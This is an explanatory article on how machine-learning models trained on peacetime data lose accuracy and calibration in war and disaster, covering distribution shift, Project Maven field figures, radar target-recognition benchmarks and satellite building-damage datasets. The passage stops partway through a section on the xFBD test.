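# How AI models trained on peacetime data perform in war and disaster

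## What changes for a trained model when war begins?

Armed forces and relief agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, map damaged buildings from satellite pictures, forecast where people will go and suggest what a commander might do next. Most of this software consists of trained models. Instead of writing rules for telling a tank from a tractor, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm fits the rules to them. The examples come mostly from ordinary times, when people can gather them cheaply and safely. War and disaster change what reaches the model, and sometimes what the right answer is. Engineers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use *distribution shift*. Research on it developed largely around civilian problems such as spam, medical diagnosis and credit scoring, but the same mathematics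 applies on a battlefield.

### What a test score measures

Suppose the task is to sort photographs of trucks into military and civilian. The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. During training, a program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the right answer, computes a penalty for the mismatch (the "loss") and nudges the numbers in whichever direction would have made the penalty smaller. It does this for every photograph in the collection, usually many times over. With x for a photograph, y for its right answer and f for the model, training makes this average small:

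(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The developers would rather minimise the average loss over all the trucks the model will classify after delivery, but they don't have examples of those trucks. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the average over the training examples is a substitute. It is a good one only if the later trucks come from the same source in the same proportions. That source is the *training distribution*, the range of inputs and outcomes, with their frequencies, that the training data came from.

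The usual test doesn't solve this problem. Developers keep back a random portion of the photographs, run the finished model on them and report the percentage it gets right. This exposes a model that has only memorised its examples, but the held-back photographs share the collection's other peculiarities. A score of 95% therefore means 95% accuracy on more photographs like those in the collection. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, points out that standard training and standard testing both depend on the same-source assumption, and that accuracy in real use can fall far below the test figure when that assumption is false.

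Military evaluators have an even harder task, because they often don't know what the real inputs will look like. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), guidance for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, warns that if a test set has too little variety, the measured error will probably differ from the true error in an unknown direction. The model may look better or worse than it is, and evaluators can't tell which from the score.

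### Covariate, label and concept shift

In the notation used here, p(x) is how often each input turns up, and p(y) is how common each class is. p(y|x), "the probability of y given x", is how probable each answer is for a given input. The reverse, p(x|y), describes what members of a class look like. Researchers have named changes in these quantities loosely. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) reports that published definitions of the same term contradict each other, and proposes a common set.

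In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, smoke over a town turns a camera's pictures grey, but the correct label for a bus in them is still "bus". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the peacetime example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night.

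A model can fail even when none of the right answers have changed, because it only approximates the true p(y|x). The approximation is decent where there were plenty of training examples and more or less arbitrary elsewhere. If smoky pictures were rare in the training data, developers can retrain with extra weight on the few they have, using the ratio of the new frequency to the old. If there were none, the old frequency is zero and the ratio is infinite, so reweighting can't help. An input unlike anything the training data covered is called *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and detecting one automatically is also hard.

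In *label shift*, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a hospital near a front line that used to receive one blast injury a year now receives them every day, but each injury looks the same on a scan as it would have before.

*Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. On an ordinary night, a car on the road at two in the morning is probably someone coming home from a late shift. Under a curfew, it is more likely a patrol or an ambulance, though the picture of the car is identical. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank this as the hardest of the three shifts to handle. Dive into Deep Learning shows why with an extreme example. If every cat became a dog overnight and every dog a cat, the stream of pictures would stay the same, so no inspection of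 the pictures could reveal the change, and someone would have to supply new correct answers.

Label shift also changes p(y|x), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains. Once blast injuries are common, an ambiguous shadow on a scan is more likely to be shrapnel. A change in p(y|x) therefore doesn't by itself distinguish label shift from concept shift. To tell them apart, one has to check p(x|y), which label shift doesn't change. For problems where the class produces the appearance, as a truck's type produces its image, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays the same.

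### The same classifier on three roads

A classifier might flag 90% of the military trucks that pass a camera and 5% of the civilian ones. If 2% of the trucks are military in peacetime, 1,000 trucks include 20 military ones, of which the classifier flags 18, and 980 civilian ones, of which it flags 49. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct, even though the classifier classifies about 95% of all trucks correctly.

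Now let the circumstances change in two different ways.

| Situation | Trucks that are military | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Military build-up | 40% | 90% | 5% | 92% |
| Civilians fleeing at night | 2% | 90% | 20% | 8% |

The change from peacetime to the build-up is label shift, because army trucks become common but each kind of truck still looks the way it did. A flag multiplies the odds that a truck is military by 90/5, or 18. In peacetime the odds before the flag are 2 to 98, so a flagged truck has a 27% chance of being military. In the build-up the odds before the flag are 40 to 60, so the chance is 92%. In principle, the correction is easy, since it only requires replacing the old starting odds with the new ones and leaves the classifier unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System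 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, applies the same correction to the logarithms of the odds by adding a constant to every prediction.

The step from peacetime to the night flight is concept shift. The military share is still 2%, but families are driving in columns without headlights, with their belongings under tarpaulins, and civilian trucks no longer look the way civilian trucks looked. The multiplier itself drops from 18 to 4.5. (If the images were so good that an expert could still tell every truck apart, one could call this covariate shift instead, since the right answer for each image would not have changed and the fault would lie in the model's approximation. With a blurred shape in the dark no expert could do it, and the same blur now more often means a family.)

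Confusing the two kinds of shift is dangerous because the people running the system can see which trucks are flagged but not which are military. During the build-up, the classifier flags 39% of all trucks. If operators know that it flags 90% of military trucks and 5% of others, they can correctly calculate that 40% of the trucks are military. Dive into Deep Learning describes the general method. On the night of the flight, the classifier flags 21.4% of trucks. The same calculation now suggests that 19% of trucks are military and 81% of flags are correct, when in fact only 2% of trucks are military and 8% of flags are correct. The calculation is wrong because it assumes label shift, which is not what happened, and operators cannot detect the error from the flag counts alone.

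### Stated confidence

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. *Calibration* is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal definition, in which a fraction p of the answers with confidence p should be correct, for every p between 0 and 1. If the truck classifier attaches "27%" to each flag, those flags are perfectly calibrated in peacetime. In the build-up the same 27% is far too low, and on the night of the flight it is more than three times too high. Yet accuracy over all trucks falls only from 95% to 93% in the build-up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy under distribution shift.

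Lehmann and colleagues found that image models became overconfident, the more dangerous kind of error, when the appearance of images changed. They tested 16 models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other corruptions. On two sets of ordinary colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points when the pictures were clean. At the third level of cloud severity, it was 44 points for models previously trained on satellite or aerial imagery and 25 for general-purpose models. At the heaviest level, average accuracy fell to 15% and the models were still overconfident. This was a mild test, because the places and sensors stayed the same and only the image quality changed.

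### Cues that hold only in the training data

New surroundings can make a model worse at recognising a truck, often because it never relied on the truck alone. Training favours any cue that separates the classes in the examples. A *shortcut feature* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases. One image classifier recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the scan, and it based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Randomly held-back test images don't expose these shortcuts because they contain the same cues,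 such as grass under the cows.

The favourite illustration is a story, probably untrue, about an army that trained a neural network to detect tanks but got one that detected cloudy weather or, in some versions, shadows. Dive into Deep Learning and Piratla both present a version as a real event. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions and traces their probable origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

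A network can learn to identify vehicles from the background alone, but this works much less well in new scenes. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud, and trained and tested networks with the vehicle blanked out. On MSTAR, the standard public set of ten military vehicles, a network named the vehicle correctly 73% of the time from a thin frame of ground at the edge of the picture, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy from background alone was 76% on scenes in the training data and 7% on new scenes.

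Those figures prove only that the shortcut was available, since a network given the whole image might still ignore the background. But the background did lower performance on the new scenes, where networks given only the vehicle scored 31% and networks given the whole image scored 23%.

### What war changes

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021) described conflict environments as "harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial" when it announced a study of military autonomous systems. The most obvious change is visual. Shelling turns buildings into ruins, smoke and dust reduce contrast, and crews weld improvised armour onto vehicles until their outlines no longer match anything in the training set.

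People also behave differently. They flee, keep to curfews, queue for water and switch off their phones, and a pattern in the data no longer means what it did a month earlier. Much of this is concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so the problem is worse than it looks from the input data alone.

Infrastructure and sensors then begin to fail. Power cuts shut down city lights and phone masts, and jamming corrupts satellite positions. Similar but milder faults occur in peacetime engineering. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, vibrating mounts and a program that supplies a temperature in Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit. Data loss is also uneven. If sensors fail at different rates in different places, the surviving data over-represents the places where they still work, which in a war are likely to be those with less fighting.

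The remaining source of change is an opponent, who, unlike smoke, seeks out a model's weak points. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that an adversary can bring about any type of shift. Suppose that one in a thousand ways of draping a tarpaulin over a truck makes the classifier miss it. If drivers drape their tarpaulins at random, accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point and no tester will notice. If the enemy finds that arrangement, he will use it on every truck, and the classifier will miss them all. The test score was correct but of no use to the defender, because it weighted each error by how often the input occurred in peacetime, while an opponent looks for the largest error among the inputs he can produce, however rare they used to be. Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern found by using a computer to search for inputs that defeat a vision model.

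That is the worst case, and real opponents fall short of it. They have to discover the weakness and have the means to exploit it, and the exploit has to work in field conditions such as mud. People who aren't enemies also react to models. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords and the shoes no longer predict repayment. Civilians who learn that driving at night draws attention will change their habits too. UNIDIR described the resulting failures of autonomous systems as inevitable and impossible to anticipate. That seems too strong for smoke and darkness, which anyone can foresee and test for. It is much more accurate for changes that somebody chooses after studying the model.

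### Recognising and deciding

Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A perception model belongs to the understanding stage and identifies what is there. In principle, someone can check its answers, for example by walking up to a truck it has identified and looking. A decision model predicts what each available action will lead to and picks or ranks the actions. Its answers are harder to check because nobody can observe what a rejected action would have led to, and because the outcome depends on how other people respond.

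For decision models that learn by trial and reward, Hodge and colleagues distinguish shifts in what the system observes, such as nightfall, from shifts in how the world responds to its actions, such as a change in tyre grip. Even with perfect information about every vehicle, a route planner can send a convoy the wrong way if it learned in a world where bridges stay up and nobody lays mines. The planner also inherits the perception model's errors. If it assumes that model's flags are 92% reliable on a night when they are 8% reliable, it will treat a column of families as hostile. In a decision-support system, which ranks or recommends actions for a human to decide on, that human can object, but may be relying on the same 92% figure.

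## How much accuracy do target recognisers lose in new conditions?

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for *automatic target recognition* (ATR), software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images that a sensor took at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles in images that another sensor took from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report on his remarks, quotes him as saying the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90% confident.

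Nobody had tried to deceive the program, and Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change lowered its accuracy. Simpson didn't say how many images there were or give an exact score for the original conditions, in which the program reportedly did well. The 90% is the program's confidence in its mostly wrong answers, not that earlier score.

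### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes an early field trial in the Middle East, on video from a small drone called ScanEagle. A few days in, the software was correctly identifying people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week in, after six updates, accuracy had risen to around 80%. The developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals.

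The 80% figure is ambiguous because "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that the software finds (recall) or the share of its detections that are correct (precision). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The book describes an early deployment in Somalia, where special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped them, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. This account and the 80% figure could both be true, even if they concern the same software, because they may use different measures. The imaginary truck classifier in the previous section, for example, found 90% of the military trucks, but only 27% of its flags were right. Neither account specifies which measure it uses.

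New terrain lowered accuracy by far more than those six updates had raised it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30% in 2022, before retraining raised them again. The models couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage.

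Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeatedly tuning a model for a narrow setting can make it worse even in other environments that its training data covered. Maven's history is consistent with this, but a simpler explanation would be that its models had never been trained on data from jungle or snow.

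Bloomberg published the most widely quoted figures in 2024, from Pentagon data comparing Maven with human analysts who worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* in Military Times, applies the same data more broadly, giving Maven's accuracy as 60% for objects overall and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither article gives a human score for bad conditions. Snow makes tanks harder for people to recognise too, so the fall from 60% to 30% doesn't show how much further Maven fell behind the analysts. Manson said the project struggled to measure accuracy partly because it lacked a human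 baseline.

Those figures are now more than two years old, and more recent public statements are vaguer. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the project, lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's achievements, but gives no number. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition on board the drones she had investigated had not been successful. Her book reports that, long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching an area 10 kilometres by 10 would produce 1,000 false detections, however many real tanks it found.

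### MSTAR, the standard radar test

None of these figures comes with the images behind it, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Research on radar images is more open. Its standard dataset is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images still rely on MSTAR.

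In MSTAR's "standard operating condition", researchers train networks on images taken at a depression angle (how far below the horizontal the radar points) of 17° and test them on images taken at 15°. Shaya trained a modern network on 3,671 images and tested it on 3,203 others. It got 99.1% right, which is typical.

Tests under "extended operating conditions" deliberately change something from the training images. The radar may point down more steeply, or the vehicle may be a different version. Other tests add noise, hide part of the vehicle, or alter the resolution or background. Liu and colleagues count more than 50 such set-ups. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists the lack of standard tests among MSTAR's flaws. Without them, different papers' scores under extended conditions often can't be compared.

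Liu and colleagues write that many methods have reached peak performance even on the popular extended tests of angle and vehicle version, but they don't conclude that the problem is solved, because the data is too clean. Every vehicle sits in the middle of its image, and most of the public images come from one grassy location. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes four depression angles in the dataset, 15°, 17°, 30° and 45°, but most images are at the first two, and some vehicles are missing from the others. Researchers usually imitate an obstacle by setting part of the image to zero, which doesn't resemble a tree or a wall.

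The ground around the vehicle, which radar engineers call clutter, also gives away the answer, as the previous section described. Do ordinary networks use that cue? Shaya reviews several earlier experiments that suggest they do:

- In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels influenced a network that was 97.6% accurate. For six of the ten vehicles, it relied on the clutter.
- Belloni and colleagues blanked out the clutter in images for an already trained network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Blanking out the vehicle instead left 27%.
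- Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

The second experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since the network had never seen a vehicle on a black background. The third is closer to what happens when a vehicle drives onto different ground. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input, and also found that networks overfit to clutter.

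### The legend of the tank detector

MSTAR is a documented case of a problem that people usually illustrate with a legend about an army network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus appears to have told the story in a BBC documentary in 1991. He and his brother Stuart published it in a 1992 article, calling it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". In a book of the same year, Hubert repeated the passage almost word for word but left out "legend". In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman thought he might have found the original study in a well-known military image collection, but the 1992 article turned out to be too early for that.

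The details of the tank story vary between versions. In the Dreyfus brothers' version, the tanks were in sunshine and the empty woods were under cloud; many later versions reverse this. In others, the network detects how the film was developed or the angle of the shadows, or has to distinguish real tanks from plywood ones.

In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a real network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no mention of a failure in the 1964 paper on the project, and notes that the team's image processing removed absolute brightness, the cue that the network in the legend relies on. The legend probably began with a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked after a talk in Los Angeles about a network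 that detected tanks. Fredkin recalled standing up and saying that the tank picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might just have learned to tell bright from dim.

### New scenes and new angles

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at depression angles from 15° to 60°, and placed the vehicles off-centre in the images. Shaya's results on the two datasets show how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of test. Random guessing would score 10% on MSTAR and 2.5% on ATRNet-STAR.

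| Dataset | Difference between training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 2° of depression angle | 99.1% |
| ATRNet-STAR | None (random split) | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, two simple scenes | None (held-back images) | 96.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR | Three new, cluttered scenes | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 15° of depression angle | 57% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 30° of depression angle | 39% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 45° of depression angle | 26% |

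To measure the effect of a change of scene, Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone or bare soil and tested it in a city, a factory and a wood. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. Most of this loss remained when the network saw only a square around the vehicle, so the background does not explain all of it. With that input, accuracy fell from 94.7% on the training scenes to 31% on the new ones.

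The square still includes some ground. Liu and colleagues also report that, in the new scenes, buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows over the vehicle, and echoes from nearby trees overlap its own. The city images show vehicles at many more headings than the training images do (one every 5° instead of every 30°), but that probably isn't the main problem. The factory images have the same 30° spacing as the training images, and the network did almost as badly on them (24%, against 22% in the city).

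In the angle experiments, Shaya kept the number of training images at 230 per vehicle type and tried all 14 possible combinations of training angles. The further the test angle was from the nearest training angle, the worse the network did, with average accuracy falling from 57% at a gap of 15° to 26% at a gap of 45°. Steep views were the hardest, and no combination did better than 42% at 60°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help, although a larger collection might. Beside these results, Simpson's 25% looks unremarkable. Going from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one is a large change of angle, and his program had to cope with a new sensor as well. (He didn't say that either sensor was a radar.)

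Adding training images from a new angle for only some vehicle types can make a recogniser worse at identifying the others. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types only at 15°. When tested at 60°, it recognised those ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at 60°. It mislabelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle, apparently because it had learned to associate the steeper view with those types. An army is likely to have similarly uneven data, with pictures of its own vehicles from every side and few of the enemy's. Its tests could also miss the problem, because the network still recognised the 30 well-covered types 69% of the time. The angle of a radar image is always known, so Shaya suggests having software pass the image to an analyst whenever the nearest training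 angle is too far away.

### Why the learned features stop working

Filters in the first layers of an image network respond to small patterns, such as an edge or a bright dot, and later layers respond to arrangements of those patterns. The last layer adds up the evidence for each class, using weights learned in training. A new viewpoint changes the small patterns that the first layers respond to.

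In a radar image, the bright dots are surfaces and corners that reflect the pulse straight back to the antenna. Behind the vehicle is a shadow that the pulse can't reach. On flat ground the length of the shadow is

vehicle height ÷ tan(depression angle)

so a vehicle 2.5 metres tall has a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15° and 1.4 metres at 60°. MSTAR's standard test, from 17° to 15°, changes it by just over a metre. The roof moves as well. It is closer to the radar than the ground beneath it, so its echo returns early and the image shows it shifted towards the radar, by 0.7 metres at 15° and 4.3 metres at 60°. A filter that learned to look for a long shadow next to a certain row of dots now finds neither. Shaya thinks that changes of this kind explain the lost accuracy but hasn't tested the idea.

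The network still has to choose a class, and it can do so with high confidence. Suppose it gives a tank seen from the side a score of 6 for "tank" and 2 for "truck". The usual formula, called softmax, converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, the share of the higher-scoring one is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

where d is the difference between the scores. Here d is 4, and the answer is "tank" with 98% confidence. From above, the tank's profile disappears and its "tank" score falls to 1. Its flat top looks a little like a truck bed, so the "truck" score rises to 3.2. The difference is now 2.2 and the answer is "truck" with 90% confidence. The network found much less that it recognised in the second image, but softmax ignores the total and uses only the difference.

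A new background can cause errors because the recogniser has learned weights for the background as well as the vehicle. If every training image of one truck showed it surrounded by gravel, gravel in any image raises that truck's score and can outweigh the evidence from the vehicle actually present.

A new sensor can change how much detail an image holds. MSTAR's images have a resolution of 30 centimetres, and ATRNet-STAR's 12 to 15 centimetres. Two metal corners 20 centimetres apart would tend to merge into one bright dot in MSTAR but show up as two in ATRNet-STAR. A filter that learned to respond to the single dot may miss the pair. Changing the radar's frequency also changes which surfaces reflect strongly.

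Viewpoint also affects accuracy on images from ordinary cameras. Piratla cites an experiment that measured a widely used object detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The detector's score on a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on the viewing angle.

### Have large pretrained models narrowed the gap?

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, and train it further on their own task. In principle, it should have better features than a small dataset could teach. Liu and colleagues found that foundation models did well compared with other methods on ATRNet-STAR. But when the scene changed, they reported official accuracies of only 12.9% to 33.6% for networks that use ordinary brightness images.

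Shaya tested the idea directly by comparing SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images, with the network used for the table above, which was first trained on photographs. Both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X still scored 79% and the other network 73%, so the radar model had picked up more from the background. In the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, both scores were very low, at 17% for SARATR-X and 23% for the other network. The official results are also very low but reverse the order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and the other network at 16.5%. Shaya concludes that the ranking depends on the details of training.

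The way SARATR-X learned may explain this result, though Shaya hasn't tested that. Its developers hid parts of each image and trained the model to fill them in. Much of a radar image is ground, so this may mainly teach a model about ground. The comparison covers only one foundation model and one way of training it, and Shaya had to enlarge the images to fit the model's input.

Pretrained optical models also did badly under the simulated cloud that Lehmann and colleagues used in their tests.

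There may be too little radar data for pretraining to work as it has with photographs. Liu and colleagues found fewer than 200,000 public radar images of targets, mostly of ships. Armed forces can collect far more in secret, as the Maven team has done since 2023 with images of Chinese vessels. In 2025 the team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that even with an enormous amount of data, the accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

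## Do disaster-response models work on disasters and wars they have not seen?

After an earthquake or a bombardment, relief agencies need to know which buildings are still standing. The United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) and the European Union's Copernicus emergency service still rely mostly on people to compare satellite pictures from before and after. *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery* (Gapp, Henry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one person can grade at most 100 buildings an hour. The 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria damaged or destroyed an estimated 160,000 buildings. Grading those alone would take one person at least 1,600 hours, and people would also have to check intact buildings to find the damaged ones.

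A trained model would be much faster, but every new disaster differs from the ones in its training data. Unlike the Maven team, disaster-response researchers publish many of their images and labels, so outsiders can measure how much accuracy the models lose on new disasters.

### The xBD dataset and its scores

Most damage-mapping models learn from a public dataset of 19 natural disasters, introduced in *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019). It contains the outlines of 850,736 buildings, with one picture of each scene from before the disaster and one from after. Annotators drew the outlines on the first picture, laid them over the second and labeled each building "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage" or "destroyed". Experts who checked a random sample found 2% to 3% of the labels wrong. The dataset includes hurricanes, floods, wildfires, tornadoes and tsunamis, many of them in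 the United States, but no wars.

For floods, a building's damage grade depends on the water, so a house with an undamaged roof counts as damaged if water surrounds it.

Intact buildings outnumber each of the other grades by more than eight to one, which makes plain accuracy a poor measure. Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings, 100 of them damaged. A model that calls every building intact is 90% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score:

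2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of damaged buildings the model finds, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of damaged buildings it misses. The useless model scores 0. A model that finds 60 of the 100 damaged buildings and raises 40 false alarms scores 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6, or 60%.

*Balanced accuracy* is the share of each class that the model recognises, averaged over the classes. The second model recognises 60% of the damaged buildings and 860 of the 900 intact ones (96%), so its balanced accuracy is 78%. That sounds much better than 60%, although both figures come from the same predictions.

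Gupta and colleagues built xBD for xView2, a contest that the US Defense Department's innovation unit promoted. The contest score is weighted 30% on the F1 score for finding buildings and 70% on the F1 score for grading their damage, both calculated over pixels rather than whole buildings.

### Familiar disasters and new ones

The organisers of xView2 held back a tenth of the xBD pictures for the final test, but those pictures show the same disasters as the training set. Like the held-back truck photographs in the first section, they share the peculiarities of the training pictures, such as the roofs of Palu, Indonesia, and the damage the 2018 tsunami did to them. To measure how much this inflates a model's score, Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, trained two models on 11 of the disasters. They then tested both on held-back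 pictures of those 11 and on pictures of the other eight.

| Model | Disasters in the test | Finding buildings | Grading damage | xView2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stream ResNet50 | 11 familiar | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Two-stream ResNet50 | 8 new | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Dual-HRNet | 11 familiar | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Dual-HRNet | 8 new | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Both models could still find buildings in the new disasters. Most of the drop in performance was in grading the damage, perhaps because a model can find a building from the picture taken before the disaster.

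This test was severe because it left almost half of the data out of training, and three of the eight new disasters were tornadoes, a type missing from the 11 training disasters. Scores fell less when Benson and Ecker held out only two or three disasters at a time. The first model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.60 and the second's from 0.73 to 0.67.

In both experiments the two models scored almost the same on familiar disasters, but one was clearly better on new ones. An agency could not have picked the better model from the contest scores. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan, 2024) reports that the winner of xView2 and a simplified version of it also did worse on new data, with the steepest drop for minor and major damage, the two middle grades.

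*BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset that allowed a broader test. It covers 14 events, including the 2020 explosion in Beirut and the 2022 fighting in Ukraine. The dataset pairs an ordinary image from before each event with a radar image from after it, because smoke or cloud often hides a disaster area from ordinary cameras.

Chen and colleagues held out each of 14 events in turn, trained seven models on the other 13 and tested them on the held-out event. This is *zero-shot use*, applying a model to a new setting without training it on data from there. They scored each model by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averaging over the classes.

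When the training data included other pictures of the same events, the models typically scored 48% to 52%. On unseen events, every model's average was below 40%. Even that overstates how well the models map buildings, because the average includes empty ground, which is one of the four classes and is easy to map. If the score for ground is 90%, an overall average of 39% means the three building classes average only about 22%. Ukraine was among the events with weaker results for all seven models, but so was Acapulco after the 2023 hurricane, so the weaker results were not limited to war. Chen and colleagues attribute both results to limited or inconsistent patterns of destruction.

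A model can sometimes adapt to a new disaster using unlabelled pictures of it. Benson and Ecker used such pictures to recalculate the averages with which a network normalises its internal signals, and also blended the network's weights from several late stages of training. Together, these changes raised their weaker model's score from 0.44 to 0.59 on the eight new disasters. Chen and colleagues tested five other methods, whose effects ranged from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Giving the models one labelled pair of images from the new event for training, and another for checking, helped more, raising the best model's average from 39.4% to 43.2%.

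More varied training data also helps. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) compares models trained on the more varied xBD dataset with models trained only on floods in Pakistan. Both did much worse on datasets they had not seen, but the xBD models generally did better than the flood models.

Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (October 2026) list unseen events and regions as a remaining difficulty in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, their review of methods from specialised networks to recent foundation models for satellite data. They also criticise the habit of ranking models by a single overall score.

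### Judging a building by its street

Hurricanes and tsunamis damage whole neighbourhoods, so buildings in xBD usually have the same damage grade as their neighbours. A model can therefore score well overall by relying on a building's surroundings (a shortcut feature) and hardly using the building itself. The overall score can hide this mistake, which matters a great deal in war.

Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built a test for this in *xFBD*. They took pictures of Palu from before the 2018 disaster and spliced in a single damaged building from pictures taken afterwards, blending the edges. The model had to compare this composite with another pre-disaster picture, taken on a different date so that the spliced building wouldn't be the only change.

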